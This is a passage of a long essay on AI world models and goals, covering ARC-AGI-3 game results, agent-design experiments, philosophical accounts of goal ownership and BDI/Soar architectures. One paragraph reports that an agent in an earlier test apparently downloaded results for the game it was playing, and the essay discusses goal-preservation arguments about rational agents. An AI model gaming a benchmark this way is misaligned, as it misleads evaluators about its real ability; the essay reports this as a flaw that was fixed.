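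The theorem also does not require the information to have any particular form. An agent could choose its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. This agent would satisfy the theorem, and a researcher could extract accurate transition probabilities from its choices, even though no part of the table predicts anything and the agent never plans. Nobody could build such a table for a realistic world, so a real agent needs something more compact, but symbolic rules, latent states or a large enough collection of heuristics would all be compatible with the theorem. Richens and colleagues say that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

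They do see an argument for explicit world models here. If an agent has to learn the information anyway, designers might as well train a model directly, which would make planning easier and let people check the agent's plans. This is reasonable, but the theorem does not show which approach takes fewer resources. There are also designs between the two. Zhu describes how a single network can both predict what will happen and choose what to do.

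The theorem's assumptions limit it more fundamentally. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, which is false even in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. It also covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose two warning lights in a factory always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which light triggers the other, but if an engineer disconnects one of them, the agent will need to know. Richens and colleagues draw on an earlier proof by two of them to conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

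None of these results concerns where goals come from. In the theorem, the agent is given every goal, and the extraction depends on this because a researcher must know the goal to interpret the agent's choice. Inferring goals from behaviour is the reverse problem, and usually starts from a known world model. An agent with its own goals might neglect some of those it was given, and would then fail the theorem's condition even if its world model were accurate.

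## What tests on unfamiliar games show about the two routes

The theorems about general agents deal with new goals in a familiar environment, whereas each of ARC Prize's games has rules that the player has never seen. The leading models scored under 1% on these games in March 2026, and by September the best of them needed fewer actions than most people. Supporters of symbolic models and of learned ones both cite this improvement as evidence for their view.

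### How the games work

ARC Prize made 135 games for the benchmark and published 25 of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a format in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. The player gets no instructions, and the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The first level of each game is easy enough to convey the basic idea, and later levels add more rules to it.

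Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Their results also set the standard for AI systems. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, the score for that level is roughly

(h / a)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Trying everything until something works therefore scores almost nothing. The full formula also caps the credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight.

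### From under 1% to almost 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, and ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays to find out why. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, in the most common failure a model noticed what an action did but could not fit it into an explanation of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour the paint to reproduce the picture in the corner.

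In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept switching to comparisons with games such as Tetris and Pong and did not commit to a plan.

GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the OpenAI one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

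With the OpenAI set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that even an AI system that could finish the games would have to explore much more than people do. ARC Prize does not consider Astra AGI, because the games have exact, predictable rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

### What Astra wrote down

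These scores matter to the argument about symbols mainly because Astra wrote notes in a compact notation that it made up for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing. Another listed which mechanisms to extend or retract, in what order and how far. These notes look much like the lists of facts and actions in STRIPS, except that no programmer chose the vocabulary. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar but less precise notes.

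In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. Earlier programmatic world models such as WorldCoder's needed someone to supply the objects. Astra wrote its own code for reading the board, although a clean grid of coloured cells is much easier to divide into objects than a camera image.

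It is less clear how much the notes contributed to the scores. They were Astra's only memory on the standard set-up, so they almost certainly helped it reach 62.7%. But it did much better when it could keep other information too. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the OpenAI set-up and only 35.2% on the standard one. This suggests that a fuller record of the game helped more than long deliberation did. The OpenAI set-up preserves hidden reasoning that outsiders cannot read, and that reasoning may well contain the same notation.

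Astra apparently also achieved its best official score without a runnable simulator. ARC Prize mentions a code sandbox only for the separate test, and under its official rules it gives models no tools. However, it acknowledges in those rules that a model might use its own tools behind the company's interface, where ARC Prize cannot see them.

### Does a runnable world model help?

Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the company SingularityNET, tested this more directly. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier agent that kept a Python model of each game, checked it against past observations, simplified it and planned with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. But it did all these things together, so nobody could tell which of them mattered.

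To find out, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?*, compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- The textual agent has to keep a written description of how the game works.
- The executable agent also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, along with code for planning.
- The simplification agent does the same, and repeatedly receives prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
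- The verification agent also receives templates for its program and tools for checking it. The main tool replays every recorded move in the simulated game and compares the result with the real one, cell by cell.

All four used OpenAI's Codex, with the same access to files and Python. Rodionov ran each on the 25 public games in June and July 2026, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

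| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a runnable model changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points compared with the textual agent. These differences are hard to interpret because each agent played each game only once per setting, and luck matters a lot in a single game. The verification agent scored less than 5 on one game with GPT-5.5 at the higher effort, and 100 on the same game with GPT-5.4. A difference that large in one game moves the average by almost four points. The experiment is evidence against a large and reliable benefit from requiring a runnable model, but it does not show that the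 requirement is harmful.

The verification agent came first all four times. If the four agents were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so the advantage is probably real. But it was sometimes small, and the agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent, weighted by price. The advantage cannot be attributed to exact checking alone, because the verification agent also received the templates, and Rodionov did not test checking without simplification.

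Model and effort usually affected the score more than the agent did. The four agents' average score rose from about 34 with the weaker model at lower effort to about 73 with the stronger model at higher effort.

In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual agent finished every level of every public game with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 95.97 to the verification agent's 98.77, but used less than a third as many tokens. OpenAI released this model after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data. Rodionov had also found that agents in an older version of the test could look for help, and one appears to have downloaded results for the game it was playing. Rodionov discarded those runs and fixed the gaps that allowed this, but only tests on unpublished games can rule out that a model has seen the games before.

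The textual agent in Rodionov's experiment could still run code, so it could write a small simulator, use it once and discard it. This is the most important limitation for the debate about symbols. The experiment tests whether an agent should have to maintain an explicit world model, but not how much the agent depends on symbols in general.

### Other agents on the same games

*OPINE-World* reports that an agent combining GPT-5.5 with a Python model, notes in English and statistics on how each kind of object has responded to each action scored 84.3% on the public games. It reports 0.5% for GPT-5.5 alone. But Rodionov's textual agent reached 58.85 with GPT-5.5 at the same effort, so most of the improvement probably does not depend on maintaining a simulator.

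The notes in *OPINE-World* let the agent record that a certain colour might affect a certain object without deciding whether it does. Code is poorly suited to this because a simulator has to predict something. In a test on five games, the agent needed more actions and more tokens to learn when it could not keep these notes.

Removing the statistics, which help the agent decide what to try next, had a larger effect. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score fell from 78.4% to 58.2%. In nine games where the removal affected progress, the agent discovered fewer than half as many effects without the statistics, but its program still covered 96% of those it did discover. It failed mainly because it had not looked in the right places. A better notation or network can't replace experiments the agent never ran, although either might help it choose the next one.

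Some teams got good results with less structure. NVIDIA reports a perfect score on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and a general coding agent that has long-term memory but no special layer for building programmatic world models. The result is self-reported and did not come from a controlled comparison. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's open-source competition with a small model that wrote and ran Python as it played. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise.

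### Proofs that a symbolic program checks

Networks and symbolic programs divide the work more clearly in mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a network can propose steps freely and the program will reject the mistakes. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which worked in a similar way, a network suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic engine derived what followed from them. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AlphaGeometry 2 and another system, AlphaProof, together reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Newer systems have gone far beyond that. The network supplies the ideas in these systems, but people can trust the results because of the symbolic part,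 which is separate and written by people. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no such checker. Rodionov points out that replaying past moves can show that a world model is wrong, but not that it will be right about a move nobody has tried.

### What researchers expected in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey also asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would need, and about 62% of those who answered put it at 50% or more. Only about 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning (AAAI, 2025), so the 62% represents roughly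 160 out of 260 people.

Researchers held these views 18 months before GPT-6 Astra, and its scores do not prove the majority wrong. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it is unclear whether Astra counts as a scaled-up version of the approaches current in early 2025. The question about symbolic techniques is even harder to settle, because researchers could disagree about whether a network that invents its own algebra while playing a game is entirely neural or half symbolic.

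### Two readings of the results

Marcus and other supporters of hybrids can point out that the first model to master these games described them in discrete, combinable symbols and built simulators and planners when it could. In Rodionov's experiment, the agent that checked an explicit model against the evidence came first every time. By Marcus's definition, a network that has learned to work with symbols is still a hybrid.

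Supporters of scaling can reply that nobody designed Astra's notation. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton has argued since 2019 that methods built on human insight eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes his 2025 view that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Rodionov's results and Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools partly fit Sutton's argument. In Rodionov's results, a better model and more reasoning usually helped more than a different agent design.

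Both sides can accept all the results so far. The hybrid camp better explains what successful systems do, because those systems plainly use symbols. The evidence favours the other side on how systems come to use symbols, though it would be too strong to say they do so unaided. Astra's developers did not have to give it a notation, but language models train on enormous amounts of code and mathematics that people wrote. A fairer test of whether networks find symbols by themselves would be to train a large model without any code or formal notation and see whether it invents something similar.

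Other experiments could test whether Astra's written symbols guide its play. A researcher could change one rule in its notes between turns, much as Li and colleagues changed a disc in the Othello network's record of the board. If the next moves followed the altered rule, the notes would be guiding the play. If the moves stayed the same, the notes would be closer to a commentary, and any model guiding the play would be inside the network. Repeating Rodionov's comparison with an agent that could not run code would also help.

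A third kind of evidence would come from testing stronger models on harder, unpublished games. If symbolic checking only compensates for a model's weaknesses, its advantage should shrink as models improve. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage fell from 6.63 points at extra-high effort to 2.80 at maximum effort. But scores were so close to 100 that there was little room for a larger gap, and Rodionov ran each condition only once. The hybrid view would have much stronger support if the advantage persisted on games where neither agent came close to a perfect score.

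The games may favour symbolic models. ARC Prize's designers wrote them in Python, with exact rules and a small set of colours, so every game has a complete symbolic description. A player who discovers that description has found the right answer, but such a notation might not help the same player fold laundry or calm an angry customer. Belova and colleagues argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions. They want researchers to build explicit abstractions for other fields, then train small specialist models on them. Their argument would be much weaker if general models came to reason equally well in those other fields without people building the abstractions first.

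### Working out what counts as winning

*ARC-AGI-3* says that goal-setting, which here means working out the aim of each game, depends partly on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". However, the standard prompt given to every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." ARC Prize therefore supplies the general goal, and the model infers from the game only what winning involves.

The agent in *OPINE-World* writes its guess about the winning condition as a Python function that returns true or false. A planner then searches for actions that would make the function return true. If the agent meets the condition and the level does not end, the guess was wrong and the agent revises it. The function is therefore a belief about the game that evidence can correct. In the same way, an employee can learn what a new manager wants without necessarily wanting it too. If ARC Prize changed "win" to "lose"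 in its prompt, a capable model could presumably use the same knowledge to fail on purpose.

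## What would make a goal a system's own

An agent that wins one of ARC Prize's games is following its prompt, so few people would say the goal of winning is the agent's own. Most people would probably say that a fox hunting for food has its own goal, although the fox never chose to be hungry. How we explain the difference depends on what we mean by "goal" and "own".

### Three senses of "goal"

In the loosest sense, a goal is a pattern that helps an observer predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Even a thermostat fits to a small degree, since an observer can treat it as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees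 and believing it is colder.

In a stricter sense, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides action towards it. List defines desires this way, as representations of a state to achieve or rankings of such states. SHRDLU's records of its subgoals fit the definition.

People also use "goal" for the quantity that designers optimised when they built a system, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. A goal in this sense describes how the system was built. Developers train a language model to predict the next token more accurately, but that does not mean the finished model wants to predict well.

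A system can also have a goal in the loose sense but not the strict one, or the reverse. A marble in a bowl reliably ends up at the bottom, but nothing in the marble represents the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite case of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none and isn't willing to go shopping. She has a target, but an observer would see no attempt to reach it.

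List worries that Dennett's definition makes a system's goals depend on the observer. List treats the success of explanations that mention beliefs and desires as evidence of real agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. His standard is also fairly strict. A simple chess computer seems to choose the move it rates best, but we could describe it just as well as a fixed rule that turns each board position into the next one, so List thinks we would be over-interpreting the computer if we credited it with real choices.

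Asking whether a goal is a system's own makes most sense when the system represents that goal as a target. A system cannot reconsider a goal that exists only in an observer's description or in the code its developers used to train it.

### Four accounts of ownership

On the simplest account, a goal is a system's own if no one else put it there. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes this intuition without sharing it. A computerised encyclopedia seems to have no goals of its own beyond the artificial one of answering questions correctly. A chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent, but that goal also seems to come from its makers.

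On a second account, a goal is a system's own if the system reflects on it and endorses it. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from higher-order desires about which desires to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) illustrates it with addiction. An addict who gives in to a craving she would rather resist fails to govern herself, but one who does not object to her craving governs herself even if she could not have resisted it. On strict versions of this account, it does not matter where the craving or the approval came from.

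Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers later adopted his view as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Philosophers also disagreed about what kind of approval counts. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later preferred an attitude he called "satisfaction", Gary Watson proposed judgements about what makes sense given one's values, and Michael Bratman proposed a person's policies.

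Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, requires more than approval. On this revision account, a system has its own goals only if it can rationally change even its final goals, the ones it does not pursue as a means to anything else. The account follows philosophers since Kant, who have usually taken autonomy to mean the capacity to "give oneself the law". Engineers, by contrast, call a car autonomous if it can drive without help.

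In the most recent account, Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), whether an agent's goals are its own depends on whether anyone has authority over it, not on where the goals came from. An agent is "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on that person's behalf, which the person created and can revoke. An agent is "autonomous", and pursues its own goals, if nobody holds a mandate over it. If one agent builds another, writes all its goals and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step. A self-driving car is delegated, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

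Ferreira separates the authority to direct or revoke a system's goals from the power to switch the system off. The owner of an autonomous agent lacks that authority but can still shut the agent down.

On a fifth account, a goal belongs to a system only if success or failure matters to the system itself, as finding food matters to an animal that has to keep itself alive.

### Testing the accounts

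The table shows what the four accounts seem to imply in five cases. Some entries extend the accounts to cases their authors did not discuss.

| Whose goal? | Origin | Endorsement | Revision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not its own | Not its own | Not its own | Not its own |
| Chess program | Not its own | Not its own | Not its own | Its own, if it counts as an agent |
| Person brainwashed overnight | Not their own | Their own | Probably their own | Their own |
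| Child raised in a religion, once grown up | Not their own | Their own, if they stand by it | Their own, if they can question it | Their own |
| Wild animal | Depends on whether evolution counts | Not its own | Not its own | Its own |

The thermostat is the only case on which all four accounts agree. Ferreira even counts the temperature setting as a minimal mandate, because whoever chooses the setting gives the device a task and can change or clear that task at will.

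The chess program exposes a weakness in the authority account. Ferreira's own example of an autonomous agent is a game-playing program that learns by playing against itself. Its developers chose winning as its aim, and it cannot reconsider that aim, but it still counts as pursuing its own goals. (A chess program that never learns probably does not qualify as an agent for Ferreira, who requires some revision in response to feedback.) The authority account helps determine who is responsible for a system's behaviour, but it seems less suited to explaining what makes a goal the system's own.

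The philosopher Alfred Mele devised the brainwashing case, which *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) discusses in detail. Pat was a mediocre father who spent years making himself a devoted one. Paul is a father who has long been content with his selfish values. While Paul sleeps, scientists erase those values and implant much of Pat's value system. Paul wakes up wanting to pay for his daughter's expensive college. He is surprised, thinks it over, wholeheartedly approves of his new priorities and takes out a loan.

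When they decide to borrow the money, Pat and Paul have similar parental values, reason equally well and approve of their own motives. But it seems that only Pat acts freely. This is a serious problem for the endorsement account, because the scientists implanted Paul's approval along with his desire. The revision account handles the case only slightly better, since Paul's reasoning is intact and he could presumably change his values again eventually. On the authority account, Paul's new goals are his own as long as the scientists keep no authority over him.

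Religious upbringing is a more ordinary case. Parents give a child beliefs and aims that the child did not choose, but many adults later examine their faith and keep it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy, someone whose education leaves her unable to question her own attitudes is in effect governed by her "programmers". So two believers with the same faith may differ in how far it is their own, depending on whether their upbringing left them able to doubt it.

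The fox is a difficult case for the endorsement and revision accounts. No person gave it the goal of finding food, and it is hard to think of a goal that more plainly belongs to its owner. But Frankfurt thought that only humans form desires about their own desires, and a fox presumably cannot decide on reflection to stop valuing food. Defenders can reasonably reply that these accounts describe self-government, which demands more than having a goal of one's own. That reply implies that a machine could fail both tests and still have its own goals in the sense that a fox does.

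### Why a strict origin test rules out people

Every human goal has causes the person did not choose, such as genes, parents and culture. If a goal is someone's own only when nothing outside them produced it, people have no goals of their own. List makes the same point about free will. If free will required control over everything that shaped a person's character and beliefs, nobody could have it, and courts couldn't hold anyone responsible. In practice, judges distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal created his own personality.

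Incompatibilists accept part of the strict view. They hold that we do not govern ourselves if causes beyond our control fully determine our motives, and that brainwashing is only a vivid example of this general problem. They can still say that people govern themselves if some human choices are not determined in this way. Sripada notes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that incompatibilists and their opponents mostly agree that a brainwashed person seems unfree. They disagree about whether this is because the person lacks ultimate control or because the manipulation damaged the person's capacities.

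Anyone who says a machine cannot have its own goals because its developers caused them therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to people. One possible answer is that a person's values can form through their capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values, or in ways that bypass those capacities. Pat used these capacities over many years, whereas the scientists bypassed Paul's.

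Bypassing alone cannot be the whole explanation. De Marco points out that even indigestion or a spike in blood sugar can influence a decision without going through anyone's judgement, and we don't normally think that this makes the decision unfree. Philosophers have therefore added further conditions:

- Michael McKenna holds that an attitude acquired by bypassing undermines freedom only if the person cannot get rid of it or weaken it before acting, and had no opportunity to assess it with her own abilities.
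- John Martin Fischer requires a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through one's character and practical reasoning.
- Mele describes a radical change. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to act in a certain way, and he was responsible for having those values. Then a recent intervention, to which he did not consent, made the action attractive and left him unable to resist it except by drawing on other implanted values, if at all.

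Paul had some time to think about his new values that morning, but he assessed them using other values that the scientists had implanted. De Marco calls cases like this the hard cases and says nobody has fully explained how such a person could later become free. Mele suggests one way it might happen. Suppose Paul always valued his own happiness most, and the scientists left that value alone. After a year, he finds that his children's welfare makes him happier than anything else. He can now endorse his implanted values for a reason that was his before the operation.

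It is easier to see how someone could recover from a smaller intervention. If manipulators implant only a strong urge to punch a friend, the victim can judge that urge by the values she already had.

Mele's condition applies to someone who already had values for the scientists to override. A newly built machine has none, so giving it a first goal is not brainwashing in his sense. But the machine may be unable to assess the goal, or may have only the standards its developers installed at the same time, which would put it in much the same position as Paul on his first morning. Changing the goals of a machine that could already assess them would be closer to what the scientists did.

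### Original and derived intentionality

Some philosophers think machines lack their own goals for a deeper reason, which is that nothing inside a machine means anything except through us. Harnad's symbol grounding problem left open whether this is true. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a map is. The philosopher John Searle argued that people have original intentionality, whereas artifacts have at most derived intentionality, which comes from the people who make and use them.

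Dennett's example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right size and weight, the machine enters a state that we can take to mean "this is a quarter". The owners then move the machine to Panama. For years, Panama's quarter-balboas were indistinguishable from quarters to an ordinary vending machine, because American mints made them from the same stock. Once the local drinks company has chosen the machine to detect quarter-balboas, the same state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Searle and Dennett can at least agree that the state's meaning has changed even though nothing inside the machine has.

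Dennett and Searle disagree about people, and Dennett explains why with a thought experiment about a robot. In it, you want to sleep until 2401 and build a giant robot to protect you in the meantime. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and set itself new subgoals, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. On Searle's view, the robot would still have only derived intentionality, because you built it for your own purposes.

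Dennett replied that we are in the same position as the robot, borrowing the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived because it exists to preserve a sleeper, then ours are also derived, because we exist to preserve our genes. Nanay (2006) calls this strategy surprising because Dennett argued that human intentionality is derived too, rather than denying that a computer's is.

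Dennett considered the objection that genes don't mean or intend anything, so our intentionality can't derive from them. He answered that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anyone representing that reason. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they beat rhythmically. He also accepted that, on this view, when the function of a mental state is unclear, there may be no further fact about what it means. Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that there is always such a fact about a person's thoughts. The dispute rests on this intuition, which Dennett did not share.

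The most useful part of Dennett's reply here is that people can ignore the purpose that produced them. Someone who decides not to have children is not malfunctioning, and we don't say the decision belongs to their genes. If people can have goals of their own despite their derived origins, then derived origins alone cannot rule out such goals in machines.

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position that would favour learned representations over hand-written ones. He told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning from its environment, but could not have it when it was created. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between a learning period, in which an internal state acquires its meaning, and a later period, in which the state can be wrong. He asked whether a whistle blows when practice ends. Many neural networks have something like a whistle, because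 developers stop training and fix the weights. But the developers decide when to stop, so it is doubtful that their decision could give the network's states a meaning independent of them.

If Dretske was right, a machine's goals could mean something to the machine, but they still might not be its own. For example, an employee can fully understand the instruction to lock the office at six, but locking it may still be only the manager's goal.

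### Whether final goals can change

The revision account faces a well-known argument that a fully rational agent would never change its final goal. Totschnig attributes it to Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent has a final goal and evaluates every action by how well it serves that goal.
2. Replacing the final goal is itself an action, so the agent evaluates it by the goal it has now.
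3. An agent that replaces its goal will stop working towards the old one, which makes success at the old one less likely.
4. A rational agent therefore keeps its final goal.

Let U be the score that the agent's present goal gives to an outcome. The agent will replace this goal only if

E[U | replace] > E[U | keep]

where E is the expected value. Suppose the agent wants to make paper clips. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps this goal and 10 if it switches to wanting staples. It might make a huge number of staples after the switch, but they don't count, because U measures only paper clips.

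The argument allows some exceptions. If someone offered the agent 5,000 paper clips to start wanting staples instead, switching would serve its present goal. But the agent would switch only to get more paper clips, without reconsidering whether they were worth wanting.

People sometimes change their deepest commitments, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument attribute this to evolution, which left us with a jumble of competing motives and no single final goal. Totschnig accepts that this explains some cases. If it explained all of them, the revision account would have the strange implication that people can have their own final goals only because they are not fully rational, and that a perfectly rational machine never could.

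Totschnig mainly objects that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He first argues that a goal's meaning depends on that understanding. The philosopher Steve Petersen had asked whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the agent has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If a superintelligent agent decided that it did not, the agent would have a reason to stop long before then. A precise technical specification would not entirely solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. Even a metre is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and a second. If someone from an earlier century had left us a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists no longer believe in, we would have to reinterpret the goal or give it up.

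Totschnig's second argument is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need some justification, such as a value they promote. He concludes that it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised, and would drop an arbitrary goal that someone had given it.

The argument about meaning is the stronger of the two. Bostrom acknowledges that an AI might discover that its earlier ways of thinking about values were confused. But an agent that reinterprets its goal has not necessarily rejected it, and the new interpretation could be just as dangerous. Totschnig's conclusion that fears of a paper-clip-making AI are unfounded is therefore too strong.

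Totschnig's argument about validity seems to assume what it needs to prove, that understanding justification makes an agent want it for its own goals. An anthropologist can understand exactly why a community considers a ritual binding without feeling bound by it. Similarly, an AI could know that people expect goals to have a justification and not care whether its own goal has one.

If Totschnig is right about meaning, the choice between symbolic and learned models matters somewhat. He says that a self-driving car's goal stays fixed because its world model covers only road traffic and does not change while the car operates. If a world model keeps growing, the meanings of the terms in a goal have more room to shift. Learned models may be more likely to keep growing than hand-written ones, but a symbolic program that revised its own concepts could also change what its goal means.

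### Where the model and the goal each come from

A goal can depend on a world model for its meaning and still have a different origin. People programmed both the rules and the aim of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. DeepMind's MuZero learned for itself to predict how a chess game would develop, but its developers chose its aim of winning.

Goals can also come from data. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave a program a road map and records of taxi journeys, and it inferred which kinds of route the drivers preferred. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour. The program acquired a goal that nobody had written down, but the preferences were still the drivers'. GPT-6 Astra got both its knowledge of the world and its general tendency to carry out users' requests from training, although each user still supplies the particular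 task.

| | Goal written by people | Goal acquired from data or training |
|---|---|---|
| **World model written by people** | Deep Blue | Ziebart and colleagues' taxi-route program |
| **World model learned** | MuZero | GPT-6 Astra |

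## Designs in which the goal is stored explicitly

In some programs, a goal is an entry in a data structure, much like a fact about the world. The program can look it up, compare it with other goals and delete it. SHRDLU stored its goals this way, which let it answer a chain of "why" questions. By contrast, researchers had to search the Manhattan network's activity to find its "goal compass". If a goal is a system's own only when the system can think about it, explicit storage seems a good place to start.

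### A delivery robot with beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design of this kind is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program with three data structures. Its beliefs are information about the likely state of the world. Its desires are objectives, which may conflict with each other. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The design draws on Michael Bratman's view that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. The program also has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, preconditions and a series of steps.

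Suppose a hospital robot works this way, and a nurse asks it to take a parcel from the pharmacy to Ward 3. The program repeats the following cycle:

1. It reads new events, such as the nurse's request, and lists the plans that fit. One plan uses the east corridor, and another uses the longer west corridor.
2. It picks the east route and adds it to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next action in the plan.
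4. It collects new events. Halfway to the ward, its sensors detect a row of beds blocking the east corridor.
5. It deletes any desires and intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible. The east route goes, but the desire to get the parcel to Ward 3 stays, because the west corridor is still open.

The program can treat the failed plan as a new event and pick the west route on the next cycle. If beds blocked both corridors, it would delete the desire as well.

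Rao and Georgeff give a practical reason for storing intentions separately. A robot using decision theory would recalculate the best route after every change, and the situation might change again before it finished. A robot running an ordinary program would follow its first route to the end whatever happened. An intention is a compromise between the two, and designers can choose how firm to make it. A blindly committed robot rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its plan, so it would keep driving toward the beds. A single-minded robot gives up the route once it believes the route cannot work. An open-minded robot also gives it up if its desires change, such as when the nurse cancels the request.

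OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in the 1990s, scheduled landings using single-minded commitment. This meant it kept to a landing order until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reschedule.

### Goals that the program adds

The delivery robot takes its subgoals from plans that somebody wrote. Soar, which *Introduction to Soar* (Laird, 2022) analyses as an architecture for general human-level AI, creates a subgoal whenever it gets stuck. According to the Soar manual, this can happen when the program has no next step to consider, has several but no adequate basis for choosing, or has chosen a step that it does not know how to carry out.

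Soar then automatically opens a "substate", a temporary workspace for solving that problem. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the substate records why the program got stuck and links back to the original task, and Soar removes it once the problem is solved. If both corridors were clear and the robot had no reason to prefer either, it could use a substate to estimate the two journey times. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how a process called chunking can then turn the solution into a rule, so the robot would not get stuck on the same choice again. Nobody wrote the subgoal of comparing corridors, but it exists only to help the robot make the delivery.

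Some systems can also adopt goals that do not serve their current task. Researchers call this goal reasoning. *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought* (Jackson, 2021) follows earlier work in defining it as the ability to "reason about, formulate, select, and manage" goals. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes one such system, ARTUE, whose planner produces a list of expectations along with each plan. ARTUE compares these expectations with what happens. If they do not match, it looks for a hidden cause and decides which goal to pursue in response. A delivery robot that expected a dry floor but found water might infer that a pipe had burst and adopt the goal of alerting maintenance, even though this would not help it deliver the parcel.

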